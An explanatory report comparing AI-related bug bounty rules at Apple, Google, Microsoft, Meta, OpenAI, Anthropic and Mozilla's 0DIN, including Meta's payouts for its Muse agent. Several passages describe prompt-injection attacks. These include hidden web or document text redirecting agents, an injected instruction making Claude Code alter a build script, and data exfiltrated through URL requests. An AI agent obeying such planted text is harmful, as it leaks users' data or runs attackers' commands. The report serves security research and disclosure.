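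The boundaries are safeguards that Google built around the model because it expects the model to fail sometimes. The model that plans the agent's actions reads web pages, which Parker says makes it inherently vulnerable to prompt injection. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, not the page's text, so the page cannot directly mislead it. Other checks limit which sites the agent may use for each task, and on some of those sites it can only read, while on others it can also click and type. This is meant to stop a malicious page about recipes from sending the agent to the user's bank.

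The agent also asks the user before it opens certain sensitive sites or signs in with a saved password, and Parker says it "tries" to ask before purchases, payments and messages. Google enforces the list of sensitive sites with a fixed rule, but the agent has to identify other consequential actions itself.

According to The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025), Google pays for three results of an indirect prompt injection (one that reaches the agent through content it reads): the agent carries out a rogue action without confirmation, it sends out sensitive data without giving the user an effective chance to approve, or the attack gets past a safeguard that should have stopped it. If the user agreed to a clear request, the report probably fails, but a misleading request may still qualify. The *Chrome Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome,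 treats a deceptive display as a flaw if it would lead a "reasonable and prudent" user into a wrong security decision.

According to the late August 2026 version of the FAQ, a page that merely changes what Chrome's AI features write is not a security issue unless the researcher can show further harm to a user. This applies even if the page uses invisible text, because filtering out all such text is impossible. Chrome also does not defend against a user pasting in a malicious prompt from a website, since Google reasons that many people copy and paste text into these features. An injection that causes unintended actions or leaks information may count as a security issue, and the researcher's report should include a recording from a fresh session, all the files involved and the model version.

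The FAQ is in some tension with the reward for getting past a safeguard. Under the FAQ, the rules that keep the model's output safe are not a security boundary, and a failure to remove hidden text is not a flaw. A researcher who only evades one filter would probably earn nothing, but one who evades the User Alignment Critic and gets the agent to act on an unrelated site would have a much better case. Parker also noted that the first version of the site restrictions tracked only sites where the agent could both read and act. A report about reading alone might therefore have concerned a protection that Google had designed but not yet switched on.

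Chrome's position on local attackers is less favourable to researchers. Its FAQ puts them outside the threat model because a program that runs with the user's privileges can replace Chrome's files, change its settings and read any data the user owns. That reasoning suits a traditional Windows desktop, but it overstates what a program can do on a Mac, where TCC blocks access to the user's messages and documents unless the user consents. A Mac program that used Chrome to reach those files would gain access it didn't already have.

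Elsewhere in the FAQ, Google accepts that abusing a Chrome component for local privilege escalation may be a valid flaw. That answer seems to fit the Mac case better, but it appears under a question about breaking the operating system's boundaries, so Google could read it narrowly. It would help for a researcher to show exactly which file the program could not open until it used Chrome.

### Android

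Google's Android rules make the attacker's starting point unusually visible. Its programme for its own Android apps, in the version of March 2025, sorts rewards by what the attacker did to get there. Google offered these maximums for the most important apps, including Gmail and its search app:

| What the attacker needs | Running code inside the app | Stealing sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the user | $300,000 | $75,000 |
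| The user follows a link | $150,000 | $37,500 |
| The user installs a malicious app, or has changed the target app's default settings | $15,000 | $9,000 |
| A position on the same network | $9,000 | $6,000 |

The reward is thus 88% lower for stealing data and 95% lower for running code when the attack comes from a malicious app on the phone. The figures for stealing data also cover only the most damaging kind, such as passwords and tokens that open an account. Google put the content of email and text messages in a lower class, so reporting a way for a malicious app to make Gmail reveal a user's messages would have earned less than $9,000.

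Neither these rules nor the Android device rules from the same month mention AI agents. The device programme mainly covers deeper layers of the system. Google offered up to $250,000 for an exploit that runs code in the kernel and up to $100,000 for one in a privileged process, while an ordinary report of a critical flaw could earn up to $15,000. Google has since revised that programme and, in April 2026, raised its top reward to $1.5 million.

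A flaw in the Gemini phone app could plausibly fall under more than one programme, because the AI programme lists the Gemini apps and the mobile programme covers Google's own Android apps. The AI programme is the obvious choice for a prompt injection in a web page. The mobile rules more exactly describe an attack in which a malicious app sends Gemini commands through an unprotected interface, although they were not written with assistants in mind.

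### Apple's rewards for permission bypasses

Apple overhauled its bounty programme in November 2025. It doubled the top reward to $2 million, for attacks comparable to mercenary spyware, and said it would pay for the demonstrated outcome regardless of the route through the system. It also said it would raise rewards for remote attacks and lower them for "attack vectors not commonly observed in real-world attacks".

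Apple's reward for a full TCC bypass was among those that fell, reportedly from about $30,500 to $5,000. In mid-October 2026, Apple still listed $5,000 for an attack from a program outside the App Sandbox, macOS's optional confinement for apps. The reward is $10,000 if the attack starts inside the sandbox and also escapes it. An attack that obtains TCC-protected data, such as photos, without a full bypass can earn $1,000.

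To claim the larger amounts, a researcher must capture a Target Flag, a marker that Apple builds into its systems to let researchers prove what they achieved. TCC keeps the user's choices in two databases, one for each user and one for the whole system. Each contains an entry called the integrity flag, which is normally set to zero and grants no permission. The attack must change this flag, and a built-in command then shows that the database has been modified. Someone who can change the flag could also add permissions for any app, so Apple treats the change as proof of a full compromise. Apple pays for a captured flag once it confirms the report, without waiting for a fix.

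This test favors researchers who can rewrite permissions over those who use another app's permissions. In the example of the game and the assistant, the game gets the user's messages without changing the databases, so it captures no flag. Even if Apple accepted the report as a flaw in macOS, the published reward for such a result would be $1,000.

The earlier inequality shows how much the cut could discourage searching. If a search costs the researcher $1,500 in expenses and lost earnings, the old reward justified it when the chance of both finding the flaw and having Apple accept it was above about 5%. At $5,000, that chance has to exceed 30%. At $1,000, the search loses money even if success is certain, so Apple will mostly hear from people who come across such flaws while doing something else, or who care more about credit than money.

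Apple's stated principle about attacks rarely seen in practice is weak evidence that it does not expect attacks on TCC, because Apple did not apply the principle consistently. In the same announcement, it raised the maximum for attacks over wireless connections from $250,000 to $1 million, although it had never observed an attack that needed only wireless proximity and no action by the user. Its remarks about real attacks also mostly concern iPhones. It says that the only system-level attacks it sees on iOS come from mercenary spyware, but makes no such claim about Macs.

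Apple raised other Mac rewards. It now pays $100,000 for a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, which checks downloaded apps before they run. That is twenty times the reward for a TCC flag. Apple calls Gatekeeper its "first and most important line of defense" against malicious software on the Mac. It says it has never received a report of a complete bypass without user interaction, and that it set the reward to encourage deeper research. In this case, at least, the reward is high partly because people so rarely find the flaw.

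Apple also pays up to ten times as much for an attack on an iPhone as for the closest equivalent on a Mac. It offers up to $100,000 for an attack in which a malicious iPhone app obtains sensitive user data. The closest Mac equivalent is $10,000 for a sandboxed app that escapes and captures the TCC flag. The Mac attack is arguably a greater achievement because it can lead to any permission in the TCC database.

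### A flaw that needs someone else's assistant

As of mid-October 2026, Apple had no bounty category for assistant apps, its own or another company's, and its reward table did not mention prompt injection. The nearest category covers Private Cloud Compute, the servers on which Apple runs AI requests too demanding for the device. Apple pays up to $250,000 for a remote attack that reads a user's requests there, and up to $1 million for one that runs the attacker's own code. Neither reward covers an assistant that follows instructions in a malicious email.

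Under its June 2026 guidelines, Apple considers any issue that affects users' security for a reward, even if no category describes it. An injection that made Siri disclose private data could therefore qualify, but Apple publishes no reward amount for one. The guidelines otherwise mention AI only in connection with unvalidated AI-generated reports, and Apple may pause people who repeatedly send them for 180 days.

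When another company makes the assistant, whether Apple pays depends on whose code failed. If the assistant obeys commands from any program that contacts it, Apple will not pay, because its rules exclude third-party software and direct the researcher to the developer. The same exclusion applies if the assistant follows instructions in an email, even when Full Disk Access makes the attack serious.

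The harder case is a flaw in macOS that matters only when such an assistant is installed. Suppose macOS doesn't properly check an app's identity, so a game can impersonate the assistant and use its Full Disk Access. Here the fault is Apple's, but Apple requires that a flaw affect the latest version of its software "with a standard configuration", and a new Mac has neither the assistant nor the permission.

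The guidelines do not define a standard configuration. The term more plausibly means a Mac with its normal protections left on than a Mac with nothing added, because the second reading would exclude the malicious app that every TCC attack needs, and the TCC category would make no sense. Apple's sample script for demonstrating a TCC bypass also supports the first reading, since it stops if System Integrity Protection, which guards core parts of macOS, is off. Giving an app Full Disk Access is an ordinary choice in the settings, so the identity flaw should qualify under this reading.

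The researcher could strengthen the report by reproducing the trick without the assistant, for example on Terminal or a backup program with Full Disk Access. That would show that the flaw is in macOS and that the assistant is only one of the programs it can affect. If the trick works only on one assistant, Apple has good reason to suspect that the assistant's developer made the mistake.

A captured flag would not necessarily prove that a bypass occurred. To show how the flag works, Apple tells researchers to give Terminal Full Disk Access and then edit the per-user database, after which the command reports it as modified. This is not a bypass, because Full Disk Access allows the edit. A program that got an assistant to make the same edit would produce the same output, and Apple would still have to decide whether macOS or the assistant had failed. If Apple has moved the database out of reach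 of Full Disk Access in macOS 27, this route is closed on current systems.

Under its mobile rules, Google pays a reduced amount for attacks on an app that the user has configured in a non-default way, and puts them in the same column as attacks from a malicious app. Apple, by contrast, requires a standard configuration for eligibility, so a disagreement about the user's settings can decide whether the researcher is paid at all.

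### Apple's warning and the new Mac permissions

In October 2026, when the reward for a TCC flag was $5,000, Apple publicly warned that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that could expose people's files, mail, messages and browsing history without their full understanding. It said the risk would grow as AI agents became more capable and autonomous. Help Net Security discussed the warning alongside that year's disclosures of AI models breaking into outside organisations' systems. It added that such access in communication apps can also compromise the privacy of the people the user communicates with.

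Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* describes the more ordinary incident that drew Apple's attention. In September, the columnist Jason Aten noticed that Meta's Muse app for Mac could read his messages, although he believed he had refused permission. Meta replied that the feature was optional and that he must have agreed to it. By Meta's account, nobody had bypassed anything. A bug bounty would have been of little use in such a case, since the app was using a permission that macOS recorded as granted.

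Apple responded by changing the permissions. In the second beta of macOS 27.3, a user who turns on Full Disk Access sees a warning that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app. The user must then approve a list of what the app will be able to do, including reading, changing, deleting and exporting all their data and browsing as them. Apple also split a broader setting, Device Control and Data Access, into two, called System & App Protection Override and Accessibility. Help Net Security reported that users can limit access to particular apps or folders and make an app ask each time. An indicator appears when one app controls another through System & App Protection Override.

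The warning screen makes it harder to argue that macOS has failed when an assistant with Full Disk Access gives away the user's files, because Apple has told the user in advance that it offers no protection there. But if a user restricts an assistant to one folder and it can still read another, macOS has failed to enforce a limit that did not exist when the only choice was the whole disk. It would also fail if one app could control another without triggering the indicator. Changes meant to inform users may therefore also widen what researchers can report.

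Apple adds 50% to the reward for a flaw unique to new features in a beta if the researcher reports it before the beta period ends. This would bring the reward for a TCC flag to $7,500. But an assistant that only escaped its folder would probably not change the TCC database, and the bonus would raise the $1,000 reward to only $1,500.

Apple leaves existing permissions valid and lets developers of disk backup and assistive apps request an exemption for new installations. Those apps keep their wide access, so a local attacker who can no longer do much with a restricted assistant may look for one of them instead.

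Apple's October warning is consistent with its low reward. Apple warned mainly about access that users grant without understanding it, while its bounty pays for ways around the system's checks. A company can expect serious harm from such access and still consider the bypasses minor or easy to find. It would therefore be a serious mistake to read the $5,000 as Apple's estimate of the danger from agents on the Mac.

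### Windows boundaries and agents

Microsoft runs a separate bounty for its assistant, Copilot, and has severity rules for AI flaws. This comparison leaves out those bounty amounts and severity ratings and covers Windows, where Microsoft's published list of security boundaries serves much the same purpose as Apple's reward categories.

An assistant may run in the user's own Windows account alongside a malicious program. Microsoft lists the separation between processes as a security boundary, so a program that broke into the assistant's memory might have crossed it. The case for a violation would be weaker if the program only sent the assistant a command and the assistant obeyed. The program would have used an interface that the assistant's developer had left open, and Windows may already have allowed it to read the same files. Microsoft makes no commitment to keep two programs' access to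 documents separate where Windows does not.

In its experimental features of 2025, Microsoft gave each agent a separate account. Microsoft's list of security boundaries includes the one between users. If an attacker got an agent to open a private folder that the user had never shared with it, the agent would seem to have crossed that boundary. Microsoft could then treat the flaw like any other boundary violation, without a new rule about AI.

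The separate account does not prevent harm from actions the agent is allowed to take. If a malicious document causes an agent to copy a tax return out of the Documents folder, and the user had allowed it to read that folder, the agent has stayed within its account's permissions. The user is harmed, but no listed Windows boundary has failed. Microsoft would have to judge such a report under its rules for AI flaws or as a failure of some other safeguard.

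### The same attack from different starting points

When a company lists a harm in its bounty rules, it commits to judging reports of that harm but doesn't promise to pay for them. Google lists an unlocked door, so a researcher who demonstrates one can expect Google to consider the harm, and can object if Google dismisses the report as mere prompt injection. But Google's amounts are mostly maximums, and the final decision is at its discretion. Apple also decides for itself whether an issue outside its categories deserves a reward.

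The size of a bounty doesn't show how likely the company thinks an attack is, though companies sometimes address this more directly elsewhere. Parker calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to browsers with agents. He also says that Google's automated tests prioritize attacks that can reach many people, such as those in adverts and social media posts, and lasting harm, such as payments and stolen credentials. No one could have inferred this from the $20,000 ceiling, because Google had offered fifteen times as much for running code in one of its main Android apps without any action by the user, an attack that is surely much rarer than a malicious web page.

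It is also hard to tell why Apple and Google pay less for attacks that need the user to act. Apple's reward for taking control of a device's kernel over a network falls from $2 million to $1 million if the user has to do something first, and Google halves its mobile rewards for running code and stealing data if the user has to follow a link. Either company may think the extra step makes attacks less likely to succeed, or may find that researchers discover such flaws more easily.

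| Attacker's starting point | Apple | Google | Microsoft (Windows only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that an assistant will read | No category for assistants; Apple may consider any issue with security impact (June and October 2026) | Up to $20,000 for a rogue action and $15,000 for stolen data (October 2025); up to $20,000 for breaching the Chrome agent's boundaries (December 2025, possibly lower since) | No listed boundary crossed if the agent misuses only the access it has |
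| A malicious program on the device | Mac: $1,000 for protected data, $5,000 to $10,000 for a TCC flag; iPhone: up to $100,000 for sensitive data (October 2026) | Up to $9,000 for data stolen from a main Android app (March 2025); mostly outside Chrome's threat model (August 2026) | Depends on the boundary; crossing between user accounts counts |
| A malicious program that borrows another company's assistant | Nothing if the assistant is at fault; probably eligible if macOS is at fault | Outside the programme for Google's own Android apps if the assistant is at fault | Stronger case if the agent has its own account |
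| A connection to the maker's servers | $250,000 for users' AI requests and $1 million for running code in Private Cloud Compute (October 2026) | Up to $101,010 in the most sensitive services (July 2024) | Outside the Windows boundaries |

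## What the makers of assistant apps pay for

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic make assistants that run on other companies' operating systems and connect to other companies' services. None of them can change what Full Disk Access allows on a Mac. Their bounties mainly cover their own code and servers, and some also cover prompt injection, in which a stranger's text changes what the model does. Meta offers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection and OpenAI up to $7,500. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, pays for flaws in other companies' AI products through its 0DIN programme.

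### Muse and its separate computers

On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, the agent whose Mac app read Jason Aten's messages, and opened Muse's previously private bounty programme to everyone. Meta pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* by Sheasha (2026), a vice president at Meta.

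Muse does most of its work in Meta's cloud. Each user gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to be isolated from the others on the same hardware, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) also reported. The machine stores the user's data and the credentials for connected services, which may include mail, a car or a home. Within it, the agent and its tools run in a closed cell with its own file system and restricted access to the kernel. A program with full administrator rights inside the cell has only an unprivileged user's rights outside it. Meta keeps the security services outside the cell because it expects the cell to process text from strangers.

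One of these services inspects the language model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other threats. A separate process, the Sentinel, handles every interaction between the agent and the outside world, and the agent cannot override it. The agent never sees the real credentials, so an attacker who gained complete control of it could not make it reveal the token for the user's mail account.

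The attacker could still try to make the agent use that account. Tymshare's user overwrote the billing file without holding the compiler's licence, and an attacker who injects an instruction to forward emails doesn't need the mail token either. Hiding credentials keeps attackers from stealing them, but Meta has to rely on the Sentinel and its other checks to stop the agent from misusing them. A prompt injection that gets past those checks is therefore a serious failure, even in a system whose designers assumed the agent might be under attack.

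To reach other users, an attacker could try to break out of the virtual machine, and anyone with a Muse account has one to practise on. According to UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch*, which relays reporting by 404 Media, Meta's bounty site lists such an escape at the $300,000 maximum. Meta's engineers had found several flaws of this kind in the weeks before the launch, and at least one could have exposed confidential internal databases. These findings, as well as the reward, suggest that Meta took the attack seriously.

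However, neither maximum was a new figure. In May 2026, Meta was already offering up to $300,000 for flaws in the servers that process private WhatsApp requests and up to $130,000 for taking over an account. It seems to have added Muse to this scale by treating an injection against one user as roughly equivalent to a stolen account. That would make sense for an agent connected to someone's mail, but it reflects the harm to each victim, not how many victims there will be.

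Bounties for prompt injection seem to have become more generous. On 25 August 2026, Meta's *Payout guidelines* listed rewards, apparently for AI products, of up to $130,000 for access to private user content, $20,000 for triggering dangerous actions or modifying sensitive data, and $5,000 for "prompt smuggling", presumably the use of hidden instructions. Two weeks later, an injection that made Muse act against its user could earn up to $130,000. Meta has since paid $90,000 for one such injection, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*.

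All these figures are maximums, and Meta's reviewers deduct for anything that makes an attack less serious. A paid report earns at least $500. The isolation in the cloud doesn't protect files on the user's own computer, where the Mac app depends on macOS permissions like any other app. Meta paid $1,000 for a flaw that let someone with access to the Mac run code with Muse's privileges.

Meta's *Terms & conditions* give researchers fairly explicit legal protection. They count as permission to test under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and Meta promises not to sue or report researchers who comply. It also waives claims for bypassing technical protections. Researchers may use only their own accounts, test accounts or accounts whose owners have consented in writing. If another company sues, Meta will make it known that it authorised the research, though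 that may not help much if the test reached that company's connected car.

### OpenAI's two programmes

OpenAI runs a security bounty for conventional flaws. In March 2026 it added a safety bounty for abuse that may not meet the definition of a security flaw. It raised the security rewards in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product now earns a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The core products include ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the platform developers use to access OpenAI's models.

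Bonuses then multiply the base reward. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the multipliers as 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, with a further one for researchers who have reached a high loyalty tier. The top total of $171,925 implies that the last multiplier is also 1.15:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

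OpenAI illustrated the increase with a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account after one click. Its reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Applying the same three multipliers to $30,000 gives almost exactly that amount, so OpenAI appears to have used the highest base reward for a critical flaw and added every bonus. A newcomer with an excellent report on an older feature would get at most $34,500, which is still over five times the old amount.

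Prompt injection falls under the safety bounty. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced, an attacker's text must "reliably" hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, and the attack must work at least half the time. OpenAI will also consider other harmful actions by its agents if the researcher shows plausible and material harm. Jailbreaks are out of scope. The maximum reward is $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem reported with clear steps towards a remedy, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a repost of SecurityWeek's article.

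The 50% rule spares reviewers from chasing attacks they cannot reproduce, but it is a poor measure of danger. An injection that works one time in five, sent to a thousand people whose agents read it, would succeed about two hundred times. The rule is also unreliable when reviewers make few attempts. If a reviewer makes ten attempts and requires five successes, an attack that works 40% of the time will pass in about 37% of tests, and one that works half the time will fail in about 38%. OpenAI's announcement sets no number of attempts, so a researcher whose attack works about half the time would do well to report many more than ten.

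SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's safety bounty covers agentic products such as the Atlas browser, Codex and Connectors (links between ChatGPT and outside services). OpenAI also accepts reports of flaws in connectors and in integrations that use MCP if the flaws can cause material harm. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting assistants to tools and data. Researchers who test these connections must comply with the outside company's terms of service, which may forbid the test.

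A flaw in a desktop app may fall under either the security bounty or the safety bounty. OpenAI sends anything that gives users access beyond their authorised permissions to the security bounty. If a malicious program could make the ChatGPT app on a Mac open files because the app never checked which program sent the command, the report would probably go there. If instructions on a web page made the app open the same files, the report would probably go to the safety bounty. OpenAI's reviewers can move reports between the two.

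Since November, that decision may make a large difference to the reward. The old reward in OpenAI's account takeover example was slightly below the maximum for a prompt injection, and the new base reward is four times that maximum. Yet an agent with access to someone's conversations and mail could leak much of what an account thief would find. OpenAI may consider injections too common to pay for at that rate, or harder to fix one at a time. It does pay well for some failures of the model itself. OpenAI (2026) raised the reward in a private programme to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats its whole set of test questions on biological risks, where it fears much greater harm.

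### Anthropic and the user's choices

Anthropic's main bounty covers its infrastructure and code. Under the policy it published in May 2026, researchers must supply a working demonstration and steps that its staff can reproduce. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers, though Anthropic invites people to email these to a different team. It runs a separate bounty for model safety, which researchers must apply to join and which requires a non-disclosure agreement, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

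The policy contains no rule on prompt injection. If an injected instruction makes Claude, Anthropic's assistant, write something false, the exclusion of model responses plainly applies. If the instruction leads to a command that the app should have blocked until the user approved it, the researcher can point to faulty code. A report is harder to classify when an app that had permission to send email sent one because of an instruction on a web page. All the code may have worked as intended, so Anthropic could treat the matter as model behaviour. Google and Meta would both count the result as a kind of harm they reward.

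Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the only assistant product that the policy discusses by name. It normally asks for permission before running a command. Anthropic welcomes reports of ways around this prompt but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates, because it is already working on a broader repair. In terms of the earlier inequality, q is very low for these flaws because Anthropic already knows about the problem and considers it worth fixing, so the lack of payments is not a sign of indifference.

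Users can also let Claude Code edit files without asking each time. In that mode it can change anything in the folder where it is working, and Anthropic accepts that other software may then run the changed files. For example, hidden text in a downloaded project could lead Claude Code to alter a build script, a file of commands for assembling the program. When the user next builds the project, those commands run with the user's rights. Anthropic holds the user who turned the mode on responsible and does not count this as a flaw. But the attacker has gone from writing text in a project to running commands on someone's computer, which is privilege escalation in the ordinary sense.

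Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* lists privilege escalation among the technical flaws it covers. It has no special rules for Anthropic's desktop app or browser extension, so the general ones presumably apply. A missing check in the desktop app that let another program read the user's conversations should therefore be eligible. However, the policy excludes social engineering, and a malicious email addressed to an assistant looks a lot like phishing. A researcher would want to show that the victim did nothing more than ask for a summary.

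Companies differ in how they reward flaws in new features. For a month after Anthropic releases something as a beta or research preview, it treats flaws there as "non-core", which makes them worth less to researchers. OpenAI pays 30% more for flaws in recent features, and Apple adds 50% for those unique to a beta. Anthropic may expect to find the early flaws itself. The three companies are unlikely to disagree much that an agent that reads mail can do as much damage in its first week as in its tenth, so the difference probably reflects how each manages its flow of reports.

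Anthropic's policy sets an amount for only two marginal cases. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation, or for a flaw that another company fixes with Anthropic coordinating. The second case is the most likely to apply to third-party extensions. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research under the policy, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. The policy bars researchers from attacking other people's accounts or keeping data they come across.

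### A buyer that did not make the product

Mozilla's 0DIN pays for flaws in other companies' AI products and divides the flaws into two groups. 0DIN's *Program Scope* puts a flaw in the app group if an attacker can use it to "achieve arbitrary read, write, or execute" through the application. Attacks that affect only the model's output go in the other group. For example, hidden text in a shared document causes a read violation if it makes Microsoft's Copilot disclose another file, but affects only output if it makes Copilot insult its user.

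The payments in April 2026 were as follows:

| Result | Example | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The app discloses files, emails or stored keys | $1,000 to $5,000 |
| Write | The app changes or deletes files, records or settings | $2,500 to $7,500 |
| Execute | The app runs commands or acts on another company's system | $5,000 to $15,000 |

By comparison, 0DIN offered between $500 and $1,000 for a jailbreak and $100 for extracting a model's hidden instructions. Ranking execution above reading and writing makes sense, since an attacker who can run commands can usually read and write as well. The categories overlap, which can affect how much a researcher is paid. Many attacks steal data by having the assistant request a web address that contains the stolen text. This is a read violation, but 0DIN lists network requests to an attacker's server under execution, which pays up to three times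 as much.

In April, half of the eight eligible apps were coding tools, such as Cursor, Windsurf and Amazon's Kiro. The list also included Copilot, Perplexity's Comet browser and OpenAI's Atlas, but no app from Meta or Anthropic. A researcher who could make Atlas run commands might have earned up to $15,000 from Mozilla, twice the maximum of OpenAI's own safety bounty. OpenAI might have treated such a flaw as a security matter, though, and paid more. Gemini in Google Workspace was also listed, but with prompt injection marked as not applicable. That seems to leave researchers very little to report, because 0DIN describes all its app violations as results of prompt injection.

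An outside buyer such as Mozilla is useful to a researcher whose report the maker would reject, or whose target has no bounty. But Mozilla can't repair Cursor or promise that Cursor's maker won't object to the testing. Its rewards also reflect what a report is worth to Mozilla, which doesn't bear the losses if an attack on Atlas succeeds, so they are even weaker evidence of expected attacks than a maker's own rewards.

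### When one attack crosses several products

The security firm Koi Security found flaws in three official extensions that connect Claude's desktop app to Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. An attacker could have used the flaws to run code on the user's computer through the assistant, according to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Claude Desktop extensions enabling remote code execution*. Koi rated them 8.9 on the usual ten-point severity scale. Because the extensions were official, it was clear which company researchers should tell.

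Suppose instead that an independent developer wrote an extension for searching notes, and that the user has given the assistant Full Disk Access. The user asks the assistant about a web page. Hidden text on the page makes the assistant search for a note whose title contains a command, and the extension mistakenly runs the command, which copies the user's messages. macOS allows this because it traces the command back to the assistant, which has permission.

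The developer could stop this attack by fixing the extension, but an independent developer may well offer no bounty. Apple would exclude the report as a flaw in third-party software. The permission did what the user had been told it would do. The assistant's maker is partly responsible because it could have required confirmation before the search or run the extension with fewer rights. The programmes differ most in how they treat the maker's share of responsibility.

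| What failed | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A check in the assistant's own code | Up to $300,000 in Muse | Up to $100,000 before bonuses | Eligible with a working demonstration | Up to $15,000, in listed apps only |
| The model followed a stranger's text | Up to $130,000 in Muse if one user is affected | Up to $7,500 if it works at least half the time | No specific rule; model responses are out of scope | Depends on whether the app then reads, writes or executes |
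| Another company's extension or service | Narrow conditions | Eligible if it can cause material harm | $100 at Anthropic's discretion if the other company repairs it | No separate rule; the result has to come through a listed app |

OpenAI's rules fit the example best. The researcher could report the injection, the connection to the extension or both, if the attack is reliable enough. Companies that use ChatGPT also carry some of the responsibility. Only an owner or administrator of a business workspace can add a custom MCP app, and OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* tells administrators to watch for prompt injection when they do. The researcher can still submit a report, but OpenAI could argue that someone else should have vetted the extension.

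Under Meta's April 2026 rules, a flaw in a third-party app qualifies only if the researcher found it by passively watching the app's traffic or if the other company had authorised the testing. Meta generally pays only when the flaw may affect more than 200,000 Facebook users. Sending a malformed title to an extension would not count as passive watching, and most extensions would not meet the user threshold. These rules predate Muse and suit apps that people log in to with Facebook. Meta built Muse's initial connectors itself, so it could hardly treat a flaw in them as a third party's. Muse can also write connectors at a user's request. If one of these has a flaw, there is no outside developer responsible, and Meta would have to decide whether code written by its agent counts as its own product.

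All these companies leave flaws in the operating system to its maker. Meta says, for example, that it will not reward reports of a security issue in Android, even if the issue puts Facebook users at risk, because it cannot repair Android. That is reasonable when it is clear which company is at fault. But in the example of the extension and the assistant, the researcher may not know at first whether macOS should have separated the two, and may have to ask both Apple and the assistant's maker.

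Reporting an attack to both Apple and the assistant's maker can break the rules of a bounty program. Anthropic tells researchers not to disclose a flaw to any third party until it has given written permission, although they are free to report similar flaws in other companies' services. Meta asks researchers to give it reasonable time before they share a report with others. Someone who sends the full attack to both companies on the same day may therefore lose a reward, or even legal protection. Telling each company only about its own part is safer, but each will then see a less serious flaw than the one that threatens users. Anthropic's policy lets it pass details to other companies, but this helps only if its staff agree that the report is worth passing on.

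Some attacks have no obvious bounty. If a stranger talks a user into giving an assistant wide access, Meta and Anthropic exclude the report as social engineering, and macOS records a permission that the user did grant. Chrome's rules exclude attacks in which the user pastes in a malicious prompt. An injection may also earn nothing if it works one time in five, targets an assistant outside 0DIN's list, and relies on an extension with no bounty and a permission the user granted months ago. An attacker who can send the same email to thousands of people has no reason to be deterred by the low success rate or the lack of a bounty.

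## What has been paid for so far

Meta published figures for Muse's bounty programme eight weeks after launching the agent. By 2 November 2026 it had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings, out of more than 630 submissions, according to eWEEK. Meta also described five of the awards. Companies usually publish one total for all their products. Meta's record is more useful because it covers a single assistant app and shows how reviewers applied the published maximums to real reports.

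### Sixty-four findings

About one submission in ten was valid, and the average award was about $18,750. A few large awards raise that average. The five that Meta described totaled $531,000, about 44% of all the money awarded, and the other 59 averaged about $11,300. Since Meta pays at least $500 per rewarded report, at most seven of those 59 could have earned $90,000.

The figures for comparison come from Meta's reviews of its whole programme: *15th anniversary 2025* (2025) for 2025, *looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) for 2024, and Meta (2021) for 2021 up to mid-December. The averages and shares were calculated by dividing rounded numbers.

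| Programme | Submissions | Rewarded | Share rewarded | Total paid | Average award | Paid per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Meta, 2021 | About 25,000 | Over 800 | 3% | Over $2.3 million | $2,900 | $92 |
| All of Meta, 2024 | Nearly 10,000 | Nearly 600 | 6% | Over $2.3 million | $3,800 | $230 |
| All of Meta, 2025 | About 13,000 | Almost 800 | 6% | Over $4 million | $5,000 | $310 |
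| Muse, to November 2026 | Over 630 | 64 | 10% | About $1.2 million | $18,750 | $1,900 |

Muse attracted about a twentieth as many submissions as the whole programme did in 2025, but cost Meta 30% as much. The average award was nearly four times as high. Part of that gap may be because Meta was paying more in general in 2026, not just for Muse. By May, it had already spent about $2 million on bounties, half of the 2025 total.

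The higher share of valid reports is weak evidence that Muse had more flaws than Meta's other products. The share for the whole programme doubled between 2021 and 2024, even though Meta rewarded fewer reports, because it received far fewer bad ones. Muse's figures also include work by invited researchers, since at least one of the five awards dates from the private phase of the bounty that Newman and Zeff mentioned. Meta's *Hacker Plus* describes a loyalty scheme that gives researchers in its top league wider access to private bounties and a 20% bonus. To qualify, they need at least ten valid reports and a signal-to-noise ratio above 0.6, so they presumably submit few reports that Meta has to reject.

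The share also doesn't show how many people had found a real flaw. Some of the roughly 570 other submissions may have described real flaws that had already been reported, and Meta normally pays nothing for duplicates. Others may still have been waiting for review in November.

### The largest award

Meta paid $300,000, the programme's maximum, for a mistake in how Muse's test system checked incoming requests. The authentication check trusted any request that had a certain header, a line of information sent with the request. A local proxy (a program that passes requests on) added this header. After Meta migrated the system and added a second layer of proxies, requests from outside could carry the same header. A researcher used this to reach conversations and access tokens on the virtual machines that Meta's employees were using to test Muse.

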